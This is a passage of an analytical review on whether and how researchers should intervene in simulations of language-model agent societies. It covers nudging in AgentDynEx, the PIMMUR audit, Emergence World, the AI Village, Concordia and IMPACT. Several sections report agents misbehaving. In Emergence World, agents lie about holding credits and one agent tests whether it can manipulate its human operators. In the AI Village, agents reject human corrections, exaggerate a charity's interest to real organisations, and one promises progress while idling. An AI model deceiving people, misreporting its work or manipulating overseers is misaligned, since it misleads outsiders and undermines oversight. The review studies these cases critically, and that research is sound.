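Automatic nudging beat the untouched run in six of the seven scenarios and tied in the seventh, both with and without reflection, so its benefit is visible without statistical tests. In the partner scenario, students kept forgetting their commitments and agreeing to work with somebody else. This never stopped in the untouched run, but in the automatic run a nudge had the professor step in and help them settle their pairs.

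However, none of the 14 scores for automatic nudging is a five, so no automatically nudged run reached its stop condition. The human operator completed one of the seven scenarios with the original configurations and six with the repaired ones.

There is some doubt about what the scores represent. The February version states that the team executed each simulation three times and selected the best run, because outputs vary and runs occasionally crash. The July version reports identical scores and doesn't mention the selection. The 42 scores therefore seem to stand for 126 attempts, and they show what each condition can achieve in three tries. They don't show how reliably a single nudged run succeeds. The selection may also have favoured manual nudging, since an operator who has watched a scenario fail twice knows what to look out for. On the other hand, it makes the result for untouched runs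 more striking, because even the best of three attempts reached fewer than one milestone on average. (The two versions also disagree about which model ran the agents. The February text names Gemini 2.5 and the July text GPT-4.)

A bigger problem is that a nudge can complete a milestone by itself. If the milestone is that the professor announces the homework, writing the announcement into the database completes it, and the score counts this the same as a milestone the agents reached themselves. Milestones that need several agents to act, such as all the students submitting their work, are better evidence that the run has recovered. A fairer score would leave out any milestone that a nudge completed directly.

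The experiment also provides no evidence for the Configuration Matrix, since all six conditions used it. Ma and colleagues left it untested because they had evaluated a similar matrix in earlier work on software design.

### Why reflection helped only the human operator

Holistic reflection improved manual nudging in six of the seven scenarios but automatic nudging in only two. The debate competition shows how a better start can help. In the original configuration, the agents began in different rooms, and 15 minutes passed before the nudges brought them together. The repaired configuration started everyone in the right room, so the operator could spend that time on the debate itself.

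Ma and colleagues explain the difference by noting that automatic nudging intervenes when something is clearly wrong. A better configuration produced fewer clear faults, so the system issued fewer nudges, and the run was often too slow to reach the later milestones in time. The operator could notice slow drift or a missed opportunity and steer the agents early, without waiting for a fault.

This is plausible, but it makes the score of 4.86 weaker evidence for minimal repair, because an operator who steers a run before anything has gone wrong is doing more than repairing it. Ma and colleagues concede that intent makes it easy for a person "to do more than nudge". They do not publish the number of manual nudges per run, so a run that scored five could have received three short remarks or constant direction. The 2.71 for automatic nudging is a better estimate of what small repairs achieve.

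If slowness is the main problem, a designer could try putting deadlines on the milestones, so that a slow pace counts as a fault and triggers a nudge. Or the designer could extend the 25-minute limit, which would show how many of these runs needed only more time.

Ma and colleagues instead suggest training an automatic nudger on the interventions of human experts. They hope this would combine the experts' ability to spot trouble with the restraint of the automatic system. Researchers are already working on learned steering for agents that perform tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "goal drift" when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In one of its examples, a verifier keeps rejecting other agents' answers, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

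When a team shares a task, an operator can measure drift against the team's goal. In a simulated classroom, the students and the professor have different goals, and the researcher sets the milestones. A nudger trained on an operator's interventions could therefore also learn the operator's preferences about how the story should go. It would be safer to train the nudger only on when the operator stepped in, and to keep the automatic system's rules for what to do next.

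### Five teaching assistants

The scores are weak evidence of whether the runs were good simulations, so Ma and colleagues recruited five graduate students who had worked as teaching assistants. Each recreated a difficult situation from their own experience, ran it, applied holistic reflection and ran it again. They rated the realism of each run from 1 to 7.

| Participant | Situation | Realism, first and second run | Milestones, first and second run |
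|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A student contributes poor, AI-generated work to a group project | 4, 6 | 2 of 4, 4 of 4 |
| 2 | A student complains to the professor about a partner's work | 5, 7 | 3 of 5, 5 of 5 |
| 3 | A frustrated student confronts a teaching assistant | 2, 6 | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 |
| 4 | A teaching assistant urges students to finish a project on time | 4, 6 | 2 of 4, 4 of 4 |
| 5 | One student answers every question in a discussion section | 5, 4 | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 |

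Automatic nudging was on in both runs, so the comparison tests reflection rather than nudging. The average rating rose from 4.0 to 5.8. The participants may have rated the second run more generously because they had just chosen the fixes themselves and knew which run came second.

The runs produced events that nobody had planned. In the first participant's opening run, the professor punished a student called Taylor without hearing his side, and the participant asked for a fairer professor. In the second run, Taylor first denied using AI and then admitted it in stages, which the participant had not asked for but found realistic. The fourth participant expected excuses and last-minute cheating. Instead, an anxious student took over the project while another criticised everyone and contributed nothing. The teaching assistant never noticed and gave the whole group an A+.

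Participant 3 got a large improvement by correcting the configuration. The student in the first run was so aggressive that a real university would have taken disciplinary action. The participant toned the student down and gave the simulated assistant the de-escalation methods from their own training.

The second participant's fix was more debatable. The simulation had stopped short of its fourth milestone, where the student goes to the professor, because the professor approached the student first. The revised configuration had the professor send students to work elsewhere, and the run then followed the planned order. But a professor noticing a struggling pair is hardly a malfunction, and this participant had already rated the first run 5 out of 7 for realism.

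For the fifth participant, reflection made the simulation less realistic. The participant had taught discrete mathematics but had not entered this in the configuration, and the simulation made it a course in quantum mechanics. The second run added more invented detail and irrelevant thoughts, and the participant described it as more like "AI slop". Reflection works from the log and the old configuration, so it cannot independently check whether a detail in the log is wrong. Both runs completed all four milestones, so the milestone score did not reveal the problem.

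AgentDynEx issued 17 automatic nudges during the case studies, and Ma and colleagues judged that 12 of them moved the run towards its next milestone. Most solved local problems by having a professor or an assistant open the session, turning a vague complaint into a concrete discussion, or moving agents to the right place for a confrontation. The other five were redundant because the 60-second check fired again before the agents had responded to the previous nudge.

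A waiting period would probably prevent this. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, describes a system that sends the agent a short message when it uses less than half of the available computing power, then waits at least five minutes before sending another. For a simulated conversation, it would make more sense to wait until every agent who heard the remark has had a turn.

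### Is it a nudge?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. As the online introduction *What Is a Nudge?* explains, they define a nudge as a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour, such as fruit placed at eye level. It must not forbid any option, as a ban on junk food would, or significantly change economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid.

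The definition fits reasonably well for the agents who hear an inserted remark. When Robin reminds the class about assignment 1, Olivia can still start work, Luffy can procrastinate, and Saul can suggest copying. Ignoring the reminder has no worse consequences than ignoring any other remark from a professor.

However, whether the remark counts as a nudge depends on its content. In the nudging prompt's example, the professor announces that assignment 1 is due now. Students lose 10% for each late day, so a deadline affects their grades. The remark is a reminder if the professor had already set that deadline. Otherwise, it changes the incentives in a scenario about late work and doesn't meet Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge.

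The definition does not fit the agent who speaks. AgentDynEx writes the finished announcement into the database, so Robin did not plan it and had no chance to refuse. The February version of the paper calls this technique "forcing an agent to speak", which is more accurate than the July version's "prompting an agent to speak". Robin also cannot avoid the effects afterwards, because the students have already heard him.

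Moving an agent also takes away a choice, although the agent can walk out again on its next turn. Agents may have reasons for being where they are. The first participant in the case studies noticed that agents chose which rooms to enter in order to avoid or confront one another. If Taylor stays out of the classroom because Jamie is there, his absence is part of the social behaviour under study, and a nudge that moves him there "for a confrontation" overrides it.

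The nudges in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* are closer to the original idea. They give the agent information, either how much time has passed or that it is using few resources, and the agent decides what to do. A simulation could treat Robin the same way by adding an observation that the students are waiting for an assignment. He might ignore it and the run would stay stuck, but if he made the announcement, it would be his own decision.

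### The reply that outcomes remain open

Ma and colleagues care most about the freedom to determine how the situation turns out. Their nudges do not decide who submits first, who cheats or which relationships form. They compare a nudge to the work of a moderator or master of ceremonies, who keeps an event moving without rewriting the script. For example, when students try to use a homework portal that does not exist, the professor reminds them to submit verbally, which preserves their intention to submit.

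The nudging prompt requires remarks to be objective and to push things along without influencing the outcome. Ma and colleagues report that none of the 17 automatic nudges introduced a new storyline or redirected a run towards a different social outcome. They had no continuations of the same runs without nudges for comparison, so this is their interpretation of the nudges, not a measurement of the nudges' effects.

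Ma and colleagues also argue that the automatic system "cannot dictate an outcome" because it has only two moves. That claim is too strong, because the limit applies only to the form of the intervention, and a single remark can contain almost anything. A professor who says "Olivia, work with Luffy" settles the partner scenario in one sentence. Even the milder nudge, which had the professor help students with their pairings, came close to the outcome that the scenario was about. Ma and colleagues themselves mention that a similar framework could steer agents towards chosen behaviours, for instance to test how many mean remarks it takes to start a fight. The outcome therefore stays open because of the instruction in the prompt, to the extent that the model follows it.

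The reply is strongest when the nudge makes an agent do something it already has a duty to do. Robin's directives require him to announce the late policy and the assignments. If the system makes the announcement for him, it carries out an instruction he failed to follow, and a study of how students react to the policy loses little. The reply does not justify making Luffy apologise or sending Taylor to face Jamie, because no directive requires either. A designer can build this distinction into the system by letting it speak for and move only the agents whose job is to run the event, and only to do what their directives require.

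## Second position: do not intervene once the run has started

Even a nudge that only carries out Robin's own directives changes what happens in the simulated class. If he forgets to announce the assignment, a student might ask about it in minute 12, or the class might quietly agree not to remind him. A researcher who makes the announcement for him in minute 4 will never find out what the class would have done. The second position therefore holds that the researcher should only watch and record once the run has started. Behaviour counts as emergent only if the researcher did not cause it, and that is hard to be sure of after an intervention.

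Much of the evidence for this view comes from research on prompts, so applying it to live runs requires further argument.

### Nudges push in one direction

Small nudges can still distort a result, because they arrive only when a run leaves its expected course. For example, if simulated students don't choose partners on their own, the monitor nudges them until they do. Each remark may be neutral, but together the nudges make the expected outcome more common.

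A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can hide. Suppose the students settle into pairs without help in a share *p* of runs. In the other runs the monitor nudges up to *k* times, and each nudge works with probability *q*, independently of the others. The share of runs that end with settled pairs is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, a population with *p* = 0.2 ends in pairs in 90% of runs with nudging, and one with *p* = 0.6 does so in 95%. Without nudging, the second population pairs up three times as often as the first. Detecting the difference would normally take a little over 20 runs of each population without nudging, but more than 400 of each with it.

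This argument applies when the milestone is itself the behaviour under study, as with the pairs, but it is much weaker when the milestone is only a precondition, such as an announcement.

### Six principles for simulated societies

Psychologists have long known that people in experiments adjust their behaviour to what they think the experimenter wants. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises the same concern about language-model agents that stand in for human groups. The research team drew up six requirements after a pilot review of 39 papers, then checked 576 studies against them. These studies were reported in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026.

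| Principle | Requirement | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Agents receive only the context and the choices they need | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents don't know the hypothesis, the design or how the researcher will judge them | 37.7% |
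| Realism | Claims about human society rest on comparison with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six. The percentages exclude studies with too little published information to judge. The team treats these percentages as upper bounds because researchers who don't publish their prompts have probably steered at least as much as the rest.

The Minimal-Control principle bears most directly on intervention. An instruction violates it if the simulation would still run without that instruction but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. A simulation of rumours needs the instruction "interact with neighbors" but not "demonstrate confirmation bias". The research question matters too. Making most agents selfish would violate the principle in a general study of how groups share public goods, but not in a study of how selfish people behave in that situation.

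The team could not rerun 576 studies without each suspicious sentence. Instead, six language models read each study's prompts and stated goal and judged whether anything in the prompts could steer the agents towards that goal. On average they flagged 50.6% of the instructions as excessive steering. (The table counts a study as a violation when at least three of the six models flagged it, so its figure differs slightly.)

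The models behind that average disagreed widely. GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 26.9%. Agreement with human judges on 33 simulations, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, with a mean of 0.49. The models often flagged personality traits, which the human judges considered a normal way to make agents differ. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, and probably somewhat high for a reader who accepts personality traits.

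To test Unawareness, the team gave the same models each study's instructions and asked them to infer the experiment and its expected result. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, most often for classic games such as those about cooperation and bargaining. In the pilot review, older models were right in 50.8% of cases, and the team concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That may be true, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

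There is some evidence that agents both recognise experiments and act on that knowledge. The team reproduced a study of balance theory, the idea that people tend to treat the enemy of an enemy as a friend. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the final configurations were balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure was 34.4%. The second version also gave the agents personalities and measured their attitudes differently, so awareness may not explain the whole gap.

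Nudges could conceivably raise the agents' awareness too. For example, a professor who keeps appearing at convenient moments to ask for assignment 1 gives them a clue about what the simulation is for. The audit did not examine this.

### Two reproductions with the steering removed

*The PIMMUR Principles* directly tests the effect of one instruction by reproducing an earlier simulation of fake news. In the simulation, 30 agents talk to randomly chosen peers over 20 rounds, and two of them start with a false story. After each round, every agent reflects and decides whether to believe the story. The original prompt instructed agents to show confirmation bias, as humans often do.

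With that instruction, 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. The team ran six stories three times in each condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 11.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The printed p-value of 0.011 doesn't match the printed *t* of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom, which would give a p-value below 0.001, but the difference is significant either way. When the team reworded the prompts, the gap was 16.1 points.

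Removing one instruction cut the number of believers by about two-fifths, to about a third of the agents. The team writes that belief convergence "largely collapsed", which is a strong phrase for a drop of that size. The agents' reasoning also changed. Agents given the instruction repeated it and endorsed the story, while those without it often asked for independent verification. Neither percentage estimates how many people would believe the story, but the lower one is closer to how the model behaves when it isn't told to be gullible.

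The other relevant reproduction is a telephone game, in which a message passes along a chain of 15 agents. The original study asked each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The team compared 100 chains without that phrase to 100 with it. The meaning of the message drifted significantly faster without the phrase, so the accuracy in the original study came partly from the request for accuracy.

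In a third version, the team asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. These chains did not differ significantly from the ones without an instruction (p = 0.079), which the team took as a sign that agents naturally distort messages. A p-value that close to the usual threshold is weak evidence that the two kinds of chain are the same.

Both reproductions ran on versions of GPT-3.5, and the size of the effects may be different in current models.

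### From instructions to interventions

The team wrote Minimal-Control for the instructions in agents' prompts and tested it only on those. Applying it to interventions during a run is an inference, and it calls for caution because a nudge differs from a prompt instruction. The agents saw the instruction about confirmation bias throughout the run, and every agent in the telephone chain received the request for accuracy. A nudge enters the record once, reaches only the agents in the room, and competes with everything else they remember. It also takes the form of an event, which the agents can ignore more easily than a command from the designer.

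Nudges are also harder than instructions to account for afterwards. An instruction is the same in every run, and a reader can find it in the configuration file, whereas nudges differ from run to run because they depend on what the agents have done so far.

Taken literally, the test for Minimal-Control would permit some nudges. A study of late homework cannot proceed until somebody sets homework, so Robin's announcement is closer to "interact with neighbors" than to "demonstrate confirmation bias". A nudge that has the professor help students settle their pairs fails the test, because without it the run would continue and the pairing might not happen. The test also applies directly to holistic reflection, which rewrites the instructions between runs.

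PIMMUR therefore supports a ban on steering, but a ban on all intervention needs a further reason. The best one is probably that if procedural nudges are allowed, somebody has to decide during the run which nudges count as procedural. That person can see where the run is heading and usually hopes for a particular result, which could bias the decision. A ban on all intervention means nobody has to make it.

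### When spontaneity matters

How much any of this matters depends on the purpose of the run. *The PIMMUR Principles* distinguishes four research objectives:

- to test whether a human social behaviour arises spontaneously among language models;
- to use agents as stand-ins for people and test whether some factor produces a behaviour;
- to engineer a population that shows a chosen behaviour;
- to describe how AI societies of any kind behave.

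The team directs its principles at the first two. If the question is whether agents develop a norm by themselves, a remark that suggests the norm to them invalidates the finding, because the norm is no longer spontaneous. A researcher who uses agents as stand-ins has slightly more freedom, because the factor under study has to come from outside. Nobody objects when the researcher adds a late policy to the classroom, but the researcher must not also push the students towards the predicted reaction.

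Someone who wants to engineer a behaviour does not need it to arise spontaneously. A teaching assistant, for example, can practise on a simulated argument with an angry student whether or not the argument arose by itself. The first position suits this purpose well.

The case against intervening is less clear-cut for research on AI societies in their own right. The team exempts studies of whether a group of agents shows some behaviour, if the group need not resemble any human one. A population with a supervisor who steps in is as legitimate a subject as one without, provided the researcher describes the supervisor as part of the system. But researchers can claim that the agents did something "by themselves" only if nobody prompted them to do it.

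### Unpredictability as a goal

*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* takes the more radical view that unpredictability is "a feature to be embraced". The paper criticises simulations that fix their tasks, environments and measures of success in advance. It proposes letting agents and their environment change each other over long periods, and letting agents revise their roles, negotiate norms and create institutions beyond the original design.

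This criticism clearly applies to declared milestones. A monitor that steers a run towards its milestones can only take it somewhere the designer had already thought of. Steering may also hide faults in the design. The paper suggests, for instance, that hallucination can expose how little agents have to check their beliefs against. In the simulated school, students who use a homework portal that doesn't exist reveal this kind of fault. If a nudge redirects them to the professor, the run recovers and the designer may never notice the fault.

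This position paper reports no experiment comparing steered and unsteered populations. Surprise is also a poor measure of how interesting a run is, since a run can surprise everybody just because the memory system lost the record of a promise. Still, the argument is a good reason to leave some runs without milestones.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World, the town simulation with five populations, came close to the second position in practice. Akkil and colleagues do not report rescuing any agents during the 15 days, although two of the populations died out. Four hidden system agents each had one job: administering town-hall proposals, reviewing blog posts, reviewing code for new tools, or writing a daily newspaper. They could affect the residents, because a rejected blog post did not raise an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain. But the designers had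 fixed the system agents' duties in advance, and these agents acted only on set triggers, so they were part of the town's mechanics rather than an intervention in the run.

The platform logged every action, remark, memory entry and vote, for a total of 70,489 actions in the reported runs. A complete log lets researchers look for problems afterwards without disturbing the run. For example, the Claude town had no punches, thefts or arson, but when Akkil and colleagues later compared its agents' statements with their credit records, they confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits and claiming to have none while they still held some.

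Without intervention, the runs could also have extreme outcomes. All ten agents in the Gemini 3 Flash town survived, but the company counted 683 crimes there. Only three of ten survived in the town with mixed models. In the company's announcement, Akkil and colleagues report that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's governance had broken down. A monitor instructed to keep agents alive would probably have prevented that vote.

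Even without intervening, the designers influenced the run, in large part through the prompts. Akkil and colleagues provided tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. They told agents that these acts were criminal, but also that agents could gain influence if they "assert social dominance through physical interactions". They instructed the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and the resource strategist, Flora, to build an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax", which the team lists among the measures that agents proposed "spontaneously".

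A similar point applies to a more striking claim in the announcement. Akkil and colleagues write that Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, and tested whether posts on the town billboard could manipulate them. They describe this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that they had not explicitly programmed. But Mira's role description told it to run social experiments and influence other agents' behaviour, and all the agents read that there were secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Mira went further than its instructions by choosing humans as subjects, but the experimenting itself came from those instructions.

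Other projects have this problem too. The PIMMUR audit found that only 37.5% of the open-ended agent societies it could assess complied with Minimal-Control, and none complied with Realism.

The differences between the towns are better evidence than the amount of crime in any one town. All five populations had the same roles and rules, so the prompts alone cannot explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents committed none. But the published figures come from one run per town, and they don't always agree. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237.

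The announcement also says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town and may have learned unsafe norms from their peers. The log only weakly supports this. One of the two Claude agents in that town committed no violations. The other, Kade, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had repeatedly burned down Kade's home and the library. Those were three of Kade's 4,122 actions. Kade was reacting to the surrounding population, as Akkil and colleagues say, but this looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm.

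In the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Live Science also asked whether agents would do the same in the real world. Emergence is itself a start-up in the agent business, and Verdict reported that the company used the study to argue for "stronger guardrails grounded in formal verification". The study did not compare towns with and without such guardrails.

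The announcement suggests that monitoring and intervening may be too slow, because populations reach tipping points and then collapse. The paper gives more reason for hope, since the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, which might leave time to act. A week would have been too late for the Grok agents, who were all dead within four days. Nobody tried to save any of the towns, so the runs don't show which view is right.

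### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, has lasted much longer. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), it had been running for 435 days by June 2026, with 15 agents active for four hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how it grew from four agents and two hours a day to 27 agents and eight hours. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat. They do real work on the internet, such as raising money for charity, and do not play human characters.

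Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told Shaastra that the Village is like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study, and that "we're just observing the agents". But the organisers set most of the goals, which last one to three weeks each, though the agents occasionally choose their own. The organisers also added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress, then stopped work 80 minutes early and resumed only after repeated nudges.

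The organisers' corrections did not always work as intended. The agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting, and one of them later wrote a history praising the group for trusting its own experience. In a game with hidden saboteurs, the agents voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

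These cases support the second position in a way that PIMMUR does not. The organisers meant to restore the facts but instead gave the agents a new event to interpret and remember. From then on, the Village's history included the agents' dealings with the organisers.

Researchers can also learn from errors that nobody corrects. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded it as proof of interest, and by the end of the project they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Correcting the first exaggeration would have kept researchers from seeing how far the claim could grow.

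But those messages went to real people. Whatever the scientific value of leaving agents alone, it does not justify letting them mislead outsiders. Non-intervention is much easier to defend in a closed simulation.

Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. It is useful for finding behaviour nobody had thought to look for, but it cannot show what the agents would have done with different goals or without the nudges.

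### When nothing happens

The main difficulty with the second position is that many untouched runs fail before they show anything. Only six of the 28 untouched GPTeam runs completed, and only four of those showed a notable dynamic. At those rates, a researcher needs an average of 4.7 runs to get one that completes, and seven to get one that also shows a notable dynamic. With a limit of 25 minutes per run, seven runs take less than three hours, which is practical. If a 15-day simulation failed as often, getting one completed run would take about 70 days of running time.

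Defenders of the second position can answer that a failed run may be a result in its own right, as it was for Akkil and colleagues. Researchers can also do more before the start. The PIMMUR team had a language model check the prompts for its own simulations, and discarded any that revealed the theory behind the experiment or told agents how to behave. A monitor can still end a failed run early to save money, since stopping a run doesn't change what has already happened in it. But researchers have to fix the stopping rule in advance and include the stopped runs in the count, because keeping only the completed ones also introduces bias.

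More runs do not help if the situation under study never arises, for instance because the professor always forgets to announce the homework. A researcher who will not intervene during the run then has to change the agents or their environment beforehand to make sure the announcement happens.

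## Third position: build the order into the simulated world and its agents

The third position is to make such preparation a general policy. The aim is to make common failures impossible, or to ensure that the agents can resolve them without anyone outside the simulation stepping in. Rules built in beforehand also avoid a drawback of nudges, which differ from run to run.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language-model agents in simulated markets, traces this idea to the "social laws" of the 1990s. These were constraints that a designer imposed to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent some freedom. It also distinguishes regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, from enforcement, which lets agents break a rule and then punishes them. If Robin must stay in the classroom, the program can block him from leaving, or it can let him leave and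 have the dean complain.

*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, warns that regimentation does not allow for exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. This is a bigger problem in social simulations, because the researcher may want to study the rule-breaking. If the simulated world refuses late homework, the researcher cannot see how students respond to a late policy. A designer should therefore block only actions that would be impossible in the situation being simulated, such as submitting work through a portal that doesn't exist, and let the students decide whether to cheat or hand work in late.

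### Concordia's game master

Concordia is Google DeepMind's open-source library for building agent populations. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues took its central idea from tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons, in which players describe what they try to do and a game master decides what happens (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). Concordia's game master is a program, usually with a language model inside it, that controls everything in the world except the agents' choices.

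An agent in Concordia only ever attempts things. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The game master updates its record of the world and sends the agent the part that the agent can see, such as its own location.
2. The agent describes in a sentence what it tries to do.
3. The game master compares the attempt with the state of the world and writes an event statement, which defines what actually happened.
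4. It updates its record, including any "grounded variables". These are quantities such as money or votes that ordinary code can track.
5. It sends an observation to the agents who would have noticed the event.

In simplified notation, the game master draws the event *e* from a distribution *p*(*e* | *z*, *a*), where *z* is the state of the world and *a* is the attempted action. GPTeam, by contrast, directly records a student's remark that he has uploaded his homework.

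Suppose Luffy tries to use the portal in Concordia. The designer could keep a grounded variable that counts submitted assignments and changes only when a student hands work to Robin in the same room. The game master would then report that Luffy looked for a portal and found none. The count would stay at zero, and Luffy could try something else on his next turn. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that tries to pay more money than it has.

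If the check is code that compares two locations, it will get the answer right every time, but a language model may not. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 two-character scenes in Concordia with GPT-4o-mini and had the game master generate the effects of each action. The same model then rated how well the effects fitted the action and the scene, and two human annotators checked its ratings. The highest average was 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so a current one would probably do much better, but it still makes sense to put the most important rules into code.

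*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which the designer can choose game masters that range from free invention to hard-coded guardrails. The designer can also configure a game master as a "narrative director" that lays out key events in advance. A narrative director interferes far more than any nudge, because it can arrange every scene. The third position needs a game master that acts as a referee, applying the same rules whether or not the run is going where the researcher hoped.

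### A dinner party in Pompeii

A game master can stop impossible actions, but refusing them doesn't get a stalled class moving. The agents need some idea of what they are waiting for and what they can do about it.

In *IMPACT*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the order into a simulation of a five-hour dinner party in Pompeii in AD 79. Ten agents running on GPT-5.4 play a host, two guests, three enslaved servants, two cooks, a dancer and a gardener. The party moves through a real house, the Casa della Regina Carolina, from the reception room to the garden, the dining room and the household shrine. Archaeologists helped define the rooms and the roles.

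Each agent has its own list of milestones. (In IMPACT, a milestone is a step in one agent's plan, whereas an AgentDynEx milestone belongs to the whole run.) A milestone has five parts:

*m* = ⟨*g*, *δ*, *C*, *φ*, *A*⟩

Here *g* is the goal, *δ* the estimated duration, *C* the room and the people who have to be there, *φ* the observable condition that completes the milestone, and *A* a list of actions lasting three to five minutes each. The condition *φ* is the important part, because it means that guests in IMPACT go in to dinner when the host invites them, however long that takes, rather than at a scheduled time such as five o'clock.

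If the estimated time runs out and *φ* is still unmet, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It works out what is missing. If its companions are present and the next milestone is in another room, it can invite them along, tell them that it is leaving, or wait. If it needs somebody who is absent, it can send another agent, go and look in person, or wait. In all other cases it waits.
2. If its choice would change another agent's plan, the program checks whether its role entitles it to ask. An agent without that authority can still talk, but its remarks may not include a request or an invitation.
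3. The program records the sender, the recipients, the type of request, the place and the desired action, and the language model turns this into speech.
4. The recipient accepts, declines or asks for clarification. If it accepts, it makes the smallest change to its own plan that will do: starting a milestone it already has, adding an action to the current one, or inserting a new milestone.

In one IMPACT run, the host wanted to watch the dancer, but she was waiting in another room. He sent a servant, who found her and passed on the request. She had already planned to perform, so she started early, and the party could go on. She could have declined the request, whereas AgentDynEx might have written her arrival into the database.

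### Nine complete runs

Liu and colleagues completed five runs of the full system and two runs each of two reduced versions. In the version without milestones, agents moved from one activity to the next by the clock. The guests also had to receive the host's full timeline, because missing information would have blocked the simulation. In the version without waiting, an agent had to take the initiative whenever a condition was unmet.

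Other reduced versions, in which the team removed the ability to issue requests, to fit them into a plan, or to choose prompting over waiting, never finished the party. This result supports the third position, but it follows partly from the design. If the host's milestone requires the dancer and nobody can call her, the host is bound to get stuck.

Thirty-seven people without expertise in archaeology then compared the three versions that worked. Each chose three of ten events and watched a clip of each event from every version, without knowing which version was which. They rated the agents' behaviour from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings from the full system.

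| What participants rated | Without milestones | Without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reasons for moving | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Timing of moves | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Handling of hold-ups | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Staying together as a group | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Overall believability | −1.2 | −0.7 |

All ten differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People noticed them because events in the clips happened out of order. Without milestones, the performance began without the dancer, and an archaeologist who watched one such scene described everyone enjoying and commenting on a dance that nobody was performing. The dancer arrived before anybody had sent for her when the simulation ran without waiting.

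The ratings are weaker evidence about the architecture than the significance tests suggest. They cover only two runs of each reduced version, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants and events but not between runs. In the version without milestones, guests also knew the whole programme, so the effect of removing milestones can't be separated from the effect of that knowledge. Five runs were completed, but calculating a completion rate would also require the number of runs the team started.

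Participants also rated individual decisions by the full system. Decisions about whether a milestone was complete and about how an agent revised its plan after a request tied for the lowest average, 5.14 out of 7. An agent that wrongly thinks its condition is unmet will keep waiting. IMPACT therefore still depends on correct judgments of progress, which the agents now make.

### Who is going to the prom with whom

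Ma and colleagues raise the main objection to better-equipped agents when they argue against a shared list of prom couples. They accept that agents do better at tasks when their memory, planning or knowledge of one another improves, but they argue that the list would remove the ignorance that much social behaviour depends on.

Suppose Bob wants to go with Felicia, who has just agreed to go with Charlie. If there is a list, Bob reads it and asks somebody else. Without one, he may spend an hour planning how to ask her, hear the news from George, and fall out with Charlie.

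Shared knowledge can also make a simulation look better than it is. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations with full access to everyone's information, such as those in which one model writes every part, with more realistic ones in which each agent had only its own information. The models did better with full access and struggled without it. Those models are old now, but a run can still go smoothly because the agents had nothing to find out.

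The best reply is that the world can keep a complete record without showing it to everyone. Concordia's location component tells each agent where it is but not where the others are, and agents receive observations only of events they would have noticed. In IMPACT, agents perceive only the room they are in, and the guests don't know what comes after the reception. A game master for the prom could likewise keep the full list and remind each student only of their own promises, so Felicia would remember her promise to Charlie and Bob still wouldn't know about it.

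This answers most of the objection, but a refusal can give away a secret. If Alice tries to pair up with Bob and the game master blocks her because Bob has already promised someone else, she learns something he never told her. The game master should let Bob make both promises and record them, since people do sometimes promise the same evening to two people. It is also slightly unrealistic for agents to remember their own promises perfectly, but less so than for them to forget a prom date within minutes.

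### Performing the programme

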